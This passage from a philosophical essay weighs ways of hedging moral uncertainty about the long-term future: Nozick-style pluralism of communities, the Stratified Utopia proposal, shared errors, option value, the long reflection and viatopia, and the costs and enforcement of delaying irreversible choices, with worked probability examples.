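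Nozick's main argument for variety, however, rests on differences in what people want, not on learning, as Bader points out in *The framework for utopia*. In his thought experiment, anyone can create a world by imagining it, and its inhabitants can leave for worlds that they imagine in turn. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world in which she would rather live. Because people want different things, there will be many stable worlds, and communities play the same role in real life. On this argument, variety has no value in itself, and a single uniform community would be ideal if everyone wanted the same thing. Nozick brings in learning to answer people who believe, falsely in his opinion, that one kind of community is best for everyone. Even they should want variety, he argues, because nobody yet knows enough to design that community.

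Moral hedging is closer to the position Nozick rejected. Someone who hedges thinks that one moral view may be correct for everyone, and a community's members can be perfectly content without having found it.

Nozick said that his framework was equivalent to a minimal state, which would keep the peace between communities and stop them from seizing one another's people or assets. Chandran Kukathas wants an even weaker central authority. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. People may form and leave associations as their consciences dictate, but no authority makes associations treat their members by liberal standards. The blog post *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* describes two of Kukathas's objections to the minimal state. It would have to collect taxes, which could make it impossible for communities that produce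 little surplus to survive, and once it guaranteed a right to leave, it would have to decide what that right involves.

A weaker centre leaves room for more kinds of community but gives small communities less protection. A community that follows a satiable view and holds 1% of all resources needs someone to stop its richer neighbours from taking them.

### A stratified utopia

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, applies the first reason for plurality to the whole universe. It contrasts "mundane" values, such as raising children or being admired by one's friends, with "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Satisfying mundane values requires only modest resources, but these must be close to home, whereas satisfying exotic values requires as many resources as possible, nearly all of which are in distant galaxies.

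The essay therefore proposes dividing the universe into shells around the Earth. People in the innermost shell would live much as they do now, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. In the shells beyond it, people would live for centuries, those further out would have mechanical bodies, and those further still would live in simulations. The outermost shell might contain no people, only matter arranged in whatever way is most valuable.

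Both sides can gain if each type of resource goes to the side that values it more. Suppose the nearby resources are worth a total of 100 by mundane values and 1 by exotic values, while the distant resources are worth 1 by mundane values and 100 by exotic values. If both types are split equally, each side's share is worth 50.5 by its own values. If all the nearby resources go to the mundane side and all the distant ones to the exotic side, each share is worth 100.

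The essay also appeals to a "Nothing-To-Mourn Principle": nobody who imagines the best future should find themselves mourning the loss of something. Converting the Earth into an efficient machine for producing pleasure would violate this principle, but according to the essay, the division into shells satisfies it. The essay nevertheless gives such a future only about a 5% chance, the product of rough probabilities for four premises: that resources go to the values that care about them most (75%), that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence (50%), that they still want different resources when the division takes place (45%), and that the division lasts (30%).

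The main objection in the comments is that some people's utopias are "mutually net negative". One person may see the natural world as full of suffering, while another thinks that living in an environment managed entirely by AI would be a kind of torture. The author replies that few people have such conflicting values about the Earth in particular, since those who worry most about suffering in nature would usually care far more about distant resources. But this only moves the conflict to the distant galaxies, where people who hold the suffering-focused view would still object to the projects of those who hold the linear view.

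The principle is an attractive test for a future, but the author also concedes that disagreements over sacred sites can make it impossible to pass. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make way for it.

The proposal also gives up most of what communities could learn from one another. It includes "firewalls" that keep information in the outer shells from reaching the inner ones, so that ordinary concerns don't come to seem trivial. People near the Earth would never find out how the more exotic experiments turned out.

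### Ten communities and one shared mistake

Suppose ten communities have equal resources and each has an 80% chance of making a decisive moral error. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten make one is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, compared with 80% for a single community.

But communities in the same civilisation are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that half the time they all rely on one judgement, which has an 80% chance of being wrong, and otherwise they judge separately. The chance that all ten fail is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.107, or about 45%. Adding more communities hardly helps, because the shared judgement will still make them all fail 40% of the time.

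A shared error is a mistake that every community makes at once, and the treatment of digital minds is a plausible candidate. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people might persuade themselves that such minds are mere tools because this is convenient, and that biased training of AI advisers could contribute. If all ten communities use advisers trained in the same way, they have in effect consulted one adviser. Forethought adds that people could design digital minds never to complain, in which case no community would hear them object.

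Factory farming may already be an example of a shared error. According to Forethought, factory farms slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year. These farms operate in countries with very different religions and political systems. If factory farming is a grave wrong, the variety among those countries has done little to prevent it.

Competition can produce shared errors too. If every community fears falling behind its neighbours, all of them may use up their resources quickly, even though using them slowly would achieve far more. To judge how much a civilisation's variety protects it, we would have to know whether its communities differ on the questions where a wrong answer could ruin the future. For example, communities with different diets, clothes and gods may all make the same assumptions about which minds matter.

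### What one correct community is worth

On a linear view, one correct community out of ten is worth only its share of the resources, or 0.1. Dividing the civilisation into communities doesn't change the average result. If each has a 20% chance of being right, two of the ten will be right on average, for a value of 0.2. An undivided civilisation with the same chance also averages 0.2.

| Arrangement | Chance that all fail | Chance that at least half are right | Linear average without copying | Linear average if all copy a correct community |
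|---|---|---|---|---|
| One community | 80% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ten, independent | 11% | 3% | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Ten, sharing one judgement half the time | 45% | 12% | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Ten, always sharing one judgement | 80% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If no community copies another, ten independent communities almost guarantee that some value survives, but they reduce the chance of a mostly-great future on the linear view from 20% to 3%. The charge that hedging secures only mediocrity is correct in this case. On a satiable view, however, one correct community is enough, because a tenth of all resources is more than that view needs. The last column of the table therefore also gives the average result on a satiable view without copying.

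Copying doesn't have to be very reliable to help on the linear view. If all ten communities adopted the way of life of one picked at random, the average would still be 0.2, so any ability to recognise a correct community raises it. Suppose that, whenever at least one community is correct, the others recognise and copy it half the time, and the other half all ten adopt a mistaken way of life. If their errors are independent, the linear average rises from 0.2 to about 0.45.

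The satiable average falls from 0.89 to 0.45, because the communities sometimes abandon the only correct way of life. A civilisation that takes both views seriously could devote most of its resources to the favoured way of life and keep a small reserve for each abandoned one. Nine reserves of 1% each would be enough for the satiable view and would leave 91% for the favoured way of life.

### Whether good values spread

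Some evidence suggests that values converge across societies. Forethought cites findings from the World Values Survey that as societies industrialise and then come to depend on knowledge-based work, people tend to move from traditional to secular values and from a concern with survival to one with self-expression. Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

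Forethought offers three possible explanations for this besides societies learning from one another's moral successes. Liberal values may have spread by historical accident, and another set of values might have spread if China had industrialised first or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Liberal values may also have spread because they suit a post-industrial economy, in which case the trend could end once human labour no longer has economic value. Or globalisation may reward conformity, because societies with similar values trade more easily and have fewer reasons to fight.

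Several of Forethought's examples involve pressure rather than imitation. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Britain pressed many other countries to abolish the slave trade, and Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after losing the Second World War. Most people would consider the last two changes great improvements, but they depended on the stronger party having the better values, and conquerors have used the same methods to spread their religions. Forethought chose these cases as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how often values spread by force rather than persuasion, but they do show that convergence alone is weak evidence of learning.

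Many past improvements also came about because victims demanded them through protests, strikes and political movements. Chickens can't make such demands, and neither can people who will never exist because a society decided not to create them.

Competition for members has a similar limitation, because it shows only which communities people like to live in. In the earlier example from population ethics, anyone choosing a home would prefer the small, very happy population to the large one. If every community copied the small one, the civilisation would lose most of the possible value on the total view, and there would be no dissatisfied residents to point out the mistake.

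Forethought describes a real case that a total utilitarian might see this way. If the fertility rate in the United States had never dropped below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people. Parents chose smaller families for reasons that made sense to them, and the additional people who might have enjoyed their lives had no say.

Nozick treated membership in a community as a test of its popularity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he noted that about 6% of adults in Israel in the 1970s had chosen to live in a kibbutz, a socialist community, and he thought Israelis had a fair choice between socialist and non-socialist ways of life. The 6% figure is reasonable evidence of what people want, but if the kibbutz members had been right about how everyone should live, it would also be evidence of how slowly a correct view can spread through free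 choice.

Communities can also gain influence by growing faster than others. Suppose the one correct community starts with a tenth of the resources and grows by 1% a year, while the other nine grow by 2%. The correct community's share falls to 4% after a century and to less than 0.1% after 500 years, even though nobody has attacked it or refuted its values.

Growth might instead favour good values. Forethought points out that people with impartial, altruistic values may save more of their wealth and have more children, because they care about benefits in the distant future. But patience is useful for almost any goal, including owning as many galaxies as possible, and people may make the most important decisions before patient values become dominant. *Stratified Utopia* cites a similar argument by the economist Robin Hanson and warns that long competition could eliminate values that need few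 resources before the division.

Guaranteed shares would stop faster-growing communities from crowding out the correct one. They would also stop the correct community from expanding unless others chose to copy it, so on a linear view its value could remain at 0.1 forever.

### People who cannot leave

Nozick's framework relies on people being free to leave a community that doesn't suit them. Bader notes that members may stay only because moving is too expensive, they are mistaken about the alternatives or they lack the willpower to go. He thinks lowering the cost of moving might require a more extensive state than Nozick wanted.

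A community could even pass Nozick's test by brainwashing or killing its dissatisfied members, because the test depends only on whether its present members would rather be elsewhere. Nozick's theory of individual rights forbids killing, but he intended his argument about utopia to work without that theory. The test also conflicts with his view that a member who has signed a contract to stay may be held to it, since someone who wants to leave and can't is no longer in the community she thinks best.

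Children are the hardest case. The blog post *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* describes parents in an isolated community who neglect their children's education so badly that the children know of no other way to live and could not manage elsewhere. Nozick wrote that someone must ensure that children learn about the alternatives, but he did not say how. Mill's condition that people experiment at their own risk does not hold here either, because much of the risk of the parents' experiment falls on their children.

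The firewalls in *Stratified Utopia* are meant to keep this kind of information from everyone in the inner shells. The essay acknowledges that this seems unjust and proposes that people could move to an outer shell when they die, if they would endorse the move on reflection. That would do little for a mistreated child, who would have to wait until death to leave.

Kukathas accepts that some communities under his scheme would treat their members badly. He argues that a person can be free to leave even if she would lose a great deal by leaving, and that many small tyrannies are better than one central tyranny. A central authority powerful enough to correct every community could also impose its own mistakes on all of them. This is a good reason to deny it a general power to improve communities, but a much weaker reason to reject narrow duties, such as teaching every child that other communities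 exist and helping people who leave to start again.

An effective right to leave can still harm those who stay. Bader considers an association that would collapse without one member, who would rather live elsewhere. Suppose she is the only doctor in a village of 100. If the aim were to have as many people as possible in the community they prefer, the other 99 could have reason to force her to stay. A defender of exit rights therefore has to value her freedom for some reason other than how many preferences it satisfies.

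### Bans and common rules

A civilisation with many communities could reduce the danger of majorities banning things that minorities prize. Suppose that a tenth of the population values an activity that everyone else finds repugnant. If these people are spread evenly across ten communities that decide by majority vote, they will lose in all ten. If they can move to the same community and take their resources with them, they will win the vote there and control a tenth of all resources.

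This defence fails if a central legislature can ban the activity everywhere, so the legislature must be unable to ban most things, however unpopular. But a legislature that can't ban a good practice that is unpopular may also be unable to stop an abusive one, and people will disagree about which practices are abusive.

The common rules can't be neutral between all moral views. Nozick distinguished "existentialist" utopians, who don't mind if others live differently, from "missionary" ones, who want to persuade everyone, and "imperialist" ones, who are prepared to use force. His framework stops imperialists from imposing their way of life, and critics have argued that he needs moral assumptions to justify this.

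Bader replies that imperialists may still live by their own principles in a community of their own. The ban on force follows from the aim of a world that is best for each of its inhabitants. Everyone's preferences about their own community can in principle be satisfied together, but preferences about how other people live often can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another reply, that anyone unsure which community is best has a reason to let the experiments continue. It also considers the objection that unrestricted conflict would be more informative, because it would show which communities can defend themselves. It answers that peaceful communities will learn this anyway as they cooperate to protect the framework.

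These replies defend Nozick's idea of utopia well, but they are less useful for moral hedging. Everyone in the ten communities that follow the three moral views could live exactly where she wanted, and the framework would count as a complete success. The outcome would still be worth −1.3 on the suffering-focused view, because what happens in other communities also matters on that view. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a similar problem about equality. Some groups might choose short, natural human lives while others lived extraordinarily long, enhanced ones. If inequality is bad in itself, the result could be a moral catastrophe even though each group had chosen its own way of life.

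The common rules also have to settle who owns what and who counts as a person with a right to leave. Nozick wanted a central authority to stop communities from seizing one another's assets, but Bader observes that the argument for the framework gives no clear account of property. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a tiny number of people might end up owning most star systems if each goes to whoever reaches it first. If everyone alive at the time gets an equal share and can't easily trade it, much of the universe could go to people who have no use for it. A rule that gives only biological humans the right to leave would trap digital minds in every community. Variety among the communities could not make up for such a mistake, and correcting it would require a central authority that could still change its own rules.

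## Postponing commitments that cannot be undone

A mistake in a civilisation's common rules does less damage if people can still correct it. The last of the four safeguards is therefore to postpone commitments that would make correction impossible, and to use the time to learn which moral view is right. Some arrangements would cause lock-in, meaning later generations could not change them. Others would create path dependence, where an early choice makes some later choices harder or less likely without ruling them out.

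### Option value

Economists studying wilderness worked out what such a delay is worth. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce a project's net benefits, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the project. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model with a tract of land and two periods. The owner can develop or preserve the land in each period, but development is permanent. At the start of the second period, she learns how much each use will be worth from then on.

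Let B₁ and B₂ be the benefits in the two periods, with (1) for developed land and (0) for preserved land, and let E[ ] be the average over everything she might learn. Her two choices are worth

Develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)]

Preserve now and choose later: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}]

An owner who forgets that she will learn something values preservation at only B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}. The option value is the difference between this value and the value of preservation when she takes learning into account. It is never negative, because someone who chooses after learning can always make the choice she would have made before.

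Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dam would be worth 2 in the first period and 10 in the second. The untouched valley is worth nothing in the first period and either 16 or 2 in the second, with equal probability. Building the dam at once is worth 12. An owner who forgets that she will learn the valley's value before choosing again values waiting at 10, because the valley averages 9 and she expects to build in the second period. But if she waits, she can keep the valley if it is worth 16 and build the dam if it is worth 2, for an average value of 13. The difference of 3 is the option value, and it makes waiting better than building at once. If the dam were worth 4 in the first period, building at once would be worth 14, and she should build despite the option value.

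Fisher points out that this calculation does not depend on risk aversion. A risk-neutral civilisation may therefore have a reason to wait, even though it has no reason to split its resources between linear views.

Fisher adds that postponement has value only because the owner learns by waiting and can still act on what she learns. The OECD likewise lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. It is doubtful that moral questions meet this condition. The valley's owner learns what the valley is worth as time passes, but there will be no date on which everyone discovers the correct population ethics.

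### The long reflection and viatopia

The best-known proposal for learning about morality before acting is the long reflection. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, describes it as a period of "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value before deciding, for example, whether to spread to the stars (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*).

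Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, makes the long reflection the second of three phases. Humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy its potential is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only afterwards sets out to achieve its potential. Ord wants people to be sufficiently confident in the broad shape of their aims before each bold step that might be irreversible, such as genetic changes to human biology, but he doesn't ask for a finished moral theory. Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, quotes and attacks these passages, along with proposed lengths from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years.

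MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia, which he describes in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as a stopping place from which society can still reach a near-best future. He compares it to the higher ground that lost travellers should climb even if they don't yet know where to go. He rejects utopianism because every generation has been confident about its ideal society and has looked foolish to its descendants. He also rejects solving the most urgent problems one at a time, because this gives no way to choose between, say, speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security.

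His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, technological capability, a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, a wide range of futures that remain possible, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. The last two are in tension. A society that protects its open future from every would-be tyrant has made at least one commitment that it needs to get right, because later generations will find it hard to undo.

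### Waiting with two linear views

Suppose a civilisation has 50% credence in each of two linear views that are indifferent to each other's projects. If it acts now, it averages 0.5 whether it splits its resources or gives them all to one view. If it waits, three numbers determine the result. Let g be the chance that somebody captures the process or that people abandon it, r the chance that an intact process finds the right view and people follow it, and d the fraction of resources lost in the meantime. If failure is worth nothing, the average value of waiting is

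(1 − g) × r × (1 − d)

The table sets d at 0.01.

| Chance of capture or abandonment (g) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

If r = 0.5, reflection has taught people nothing, because a coin toss between the two views would also be right half the time, and waiting is always worse than acting now. If r = 0.7, waiting is better only if g is below about 28%.

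Capture is so damaging in the table because the formula assumes that the people who seize control want something neither view values. If they instead imposed one of the two views at random, capture would be worth about 0.5 on average, and waiting would average 0.63 even with g at 0.3.

Waiting can raise the average outcome, but it isn't a hedge if it also adds risk. With g at 0.1 and r at 0.7, waiting gives the civilisation a 63% chance of 0.99 and a 37% chance of nothing, whereas an immediate split guarantees 0.5. If the civilisation takes square roots before averaging, as in the earlier discussion of risk aversion, the split scores 0.71 and waiting scores 0.63, so it should split at once.

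This changes if people can recognise that their reflection has failed. Suppose an intact process finds the right view 70% of the time and is otherwise inconclusive, in which case the civilisation splits its resources. Waiting then averages 0.76, and it also wins under the square-root rule, by 0.82 to 0.71. Much of the benefit of waiting therefore depends on a willingness to hedge if reflection is inconclusive.

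In the three-view case, a confident wrong answer can be worse than no answer. Suppose that w is still 3, g is 0.1 and d is 0.01, and that after reflection the civilisation has a 70% chance of endorsing the right view and a 15% chance of endorsing each of the other two. It then gives all its resources to the view it endorses. On the suffering-focused view, the 15% chance of wrongly endorsing the linear view lowers the expected value by 0.45, nearly two-thirds of what the 70% chance of success adds. Weighted by credence, the expected value of waiting is about 0.55, only slightly more than the 0.50 available now from the 0/1/99 division. If the civilisation sets aside 1% for the satiable view whatever it concludes, the expected value rises to about 0.62.

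### Galaxies lost to delay

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so galaxies are continually passing out of reach, even for a ship travelling at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that humanity could still affect about 20 billion galaxies and loses about three of them a year. The relative loss is tiny, about one part in 5 billion a year. The next table adds the average value of waiting to his figures, with g at 0.1 and r at 0.7.

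| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost | Average value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.63 |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.63 |
| 100 million years | 2% | 0.62 |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 0.50 |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 0.13 |

A loss of 1%, the figure used for d above, corresponds to a delay of about 50 million years. Ord argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what civilisation does in each galaxy, by as little as one part in 5 billion. His proportions hardly change for ships travelling at 2% to 100% of the speed of light. They depend on the standard model of cosmology, and he warns that the limits might not apply if the universe's expansion turned out not to accelerate.

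Even the longest proposed reflection would lose only a small share of the reachable galaxies, which matters little on a linear view. The risk of capture during the wait matters far more. If each century carried a 1% chance that the process would be lost, waiting would stop being worthwhile after about 3,300 years with r at 0.7. A reflection of 10,000 years could keep g down to 10% only if the risk stayed near 0.1% a century, and a reflection of a million years would need a risk near 0.001%. No human institution's record supports an estimate that low, so Ord's first phase has to provide more safety than anyone has yet seen.

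### Deaths during the delay

The calculation is very different if only the interests of people alive today count. Bostrom (2026) makes this assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers when to launch AI far more capable than people. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because it could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Launching it immediately therefore lengthens their lives on average unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97%. If it extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be about 33%.

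Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time. The best delay is usually a few years at most, although it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. Preferring earlier benefits lengthens the delay in this basic version of the model, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less.

These results concern one technology and one deliberately narrow moral standpoint. A reply to critics in the discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* suggests that this standpoint may be only one "caucus" in a moral parliament. Bostrom notes that one of his earlier papers, which counted all possible future people, found that very long delays could be best if they reduced existential risk.

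The loss from a delay differs enormously between the two standpoints. Holding back life-extending technology for 40 years would deprive most people now alive of nearly all its benefits. For a total utilitarian who cares about the reachable galaxies, a 40-year delay in settling them loses about eight parts in a billion. This suggests a compromise of developing medicine quickly and settling space slowly. A civilisation can cure diseases before it decides what to build in other galaxies, and MacAskill's list for viatopia includes abundance and advanced technology.

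The compromise has two limits. Ord counts some changes to human biology among the steps that may be irreversible, and extreme life extension could be one of them if the people who hold power never die. If medicine also depends on launching superintelligence, then pursuing medicine quickly may determine who controls the postponed decisions.

### Who enforces the delay

Hanson thinks no ordinary society could put off irreversible change for long enough. He argues that many small local choices move in the same direction and, within a few decades, add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty, so irreversible change seldom needs a bold, deliberate act. Preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson says such coordination would deserve the name "world government".

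In the passages Hanson quotes, Ord expects that existential security would need only minimal binding international constraints, enough to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He shares the worry that a single point of control could lead to global totalitarianism or permanently lock in bad values. But his constraints would protect humanity from catastrophe during the first phase, and they don't answer Hanson's question of what would keep billions of people from drifting into irreversible changes during the second.

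The force a delay requires depends on what people agree to delay. Expeditions to other galaxies would probably be few and easy to spot, so a ban on them might need only modest policing. A ban on altering human biology would need inspectors in every clinic, and no inspector could stop a gradual change in attitudes to family or religion. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for limited times. His criticism is much weaker against a narrow moratorium on settling space than against the idea of a whole society pausing to think.

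In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) objects that many people would have to give up short-term gains, and that only authoritarian institutions could make them do so. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* cites both critics for the related point that making the pause safe may already require the decisions it was meant to defer. For example, if existential security requires a world government, humanity would have to choose its constitution before the reflection begins.

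These objections bear on g, which combines the risk that somebody breaks the moratorium with the risk that its enforcers abuse their power. Suppose weak enforcement makes the first risk 30% and the second 5%, while strong enforcement reverses the two figures. Stronger enforcement then doesn't help, because g is about 34% either way and waiting averages 0.46, which is worse than acting now. If institutions could hold both risks to 10%, g would be 19% and waiting would average 0.56.

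Hanson's other main worry is that the pause might never end. People who grew up in a static world of debate might come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could also veto every proposal. Suppose that once a century each group independently has an 80% chance of agreeing to end the pause. With 10 groups, they would all agree after about nine centuries on average. With 100 groups, it would take about 490 billion years, by which time all but our small cluster of galaxies would be permanently out of reach.

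A fixed end date would remove the veto, since the pause would lapse unless people renewed it. The civilisation would have to act at the deadline with whatever it had learned. A date set centuries in advance would also tempt each faction to build up its strength for when the restrictions ended.

### Finding the right view and following it

Even a perfectly safe period of reflection is useless if the people in charge ignore its conclusions. Forethought distinguishes two ways of wanting to do good. Alice might help the poor because she believes that is best, but keep helping them even if she learned that something else was better. Or she might want to do whatever is best, and change what she does when she learns what that is. Only people with the second motive have a reason to wait for moral knowledge, and many motives that now pass for moral concern may be of the first kind.

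The chance r is therefore the chance that an intact process finds the right view multiplied by the chance that people follow its answer. Suppose the first chance is 90%, with g still at 0.1 and d at 0.01. Waiting then beats an immediate split only if people follow the answer more than about 62% of the time. If they follow it half the time, waiting averages 0.40.

Forethought expects advanced AI to make reflection abundant. Each person might run billions of simulated inquiries, each lasting what would feel like millions of years. That could resolve disagreements that rest on factual errors or on reasoning mistakes people would admit once they were pointed out, but it wouldn't help someone who didn't want to know the answer.

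Some readers of drafts of Forethought's essay were so confident in reflection that they thought even a global dictator would probably discover what is valuable and bring it about. If they were right, capture would hardly matter and a strong enforcer would pose little danger. Their view requires great faith in the dictator's curiosity and her willingness to act against her own interests.

Reflection might also drive people's views apart. Forethought compares this to two people walking from the same spot. After 10 metres they are close together whatever their directions, but after 100 miles they are far apart even if their directions differ only slightly. Today's agreement on health and wealth is weak evidence that people will agree later, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, a hedonist and someone who wants people's preferences satisfied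 may disagree completely about what to do next. People could also alter their own minds or rely on AI advisers with different training, which would push their views further apart.

If moral reflection were just a random walk, more of it would make matters worse. Two people who each take 100 random steps from the same point typically end up about 14 steps apart, and after 10,000 steps they are about 140 apart. Real reflection presumably corrects some errors, so the comparison exaggerates, but it shows that longer reflection improves r only if this correction is stronger than the random movement. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are too flawed to handle extremely powerful technologies and need a long process to correct their flaws, one that "may or may not end up succeeding".

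Disagreement at the end of the process of reflection would not necessarily mean that it had failed. If there are no objective moral facts, the right view for each person may be the one she would hold after ideal reflection, and these views may differ. Each person would still benefit from working out her own view before dividing the galaxies with others. The civilisation would then need to divide resources and bargain as much as it does now, although if people have linear aims and incompatible ideals, doing so might not secure much more than half the possible value.

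### What changes while people wait

Waiting also has irreversible consequences. Present practices continue in the meantime. If the law treats digital minds as property, postponing a decision about their rights leaves them as property, perhaps for centuries. A temporary ban on creating them avoids this, but it also prevents whatever good lives they might have had. On the suffering-focused view, a long pause that left factory farming in place would prolong a catastrophe.

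Waiting also changes who will eventually decide, because faster-growing communities gain influence in the meantime. Some opportunities for trade disappear once everyone is rich. These changes can become permanent without anyone choosing them.

The choice is rarely between an irreversible action and doing nothing. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far an action's effects would fade on their own and how far people could undo them if they tried. The harm from delay also varies, because waiting may gradually reduce the benefits or mean missing a brief opportunity altogether.

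In the example with two linear views, suppose the civilisation picks one at random and starts using its resources accordingly, while continuing to reflect. It later reaches and follows the right conclusion 70% of the time, as before, but changing course uses up a fraction k of the resources. The average result is 0.7 − 0.35k. If switching uses up 40%, the average is 0.56, which is better than the 0.49 from waiting with g at 0.3 but worse than the 0.62 with g at 0.1. Starting early in a way that people can partly reverse may therefore be better than a pause that needs a dangerously powerful enforcer.

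The figure of 0.56 generously assumes that nobody captures the process after it starts and that settlers remain as willing to change course as people who waited. MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open, and a civilisation could lease out star systems instead of giving them away. But a lease is temporary only if the lessor can end it, and a settlement that has spent a thousand years building up a star system may be strong enough to keep it.
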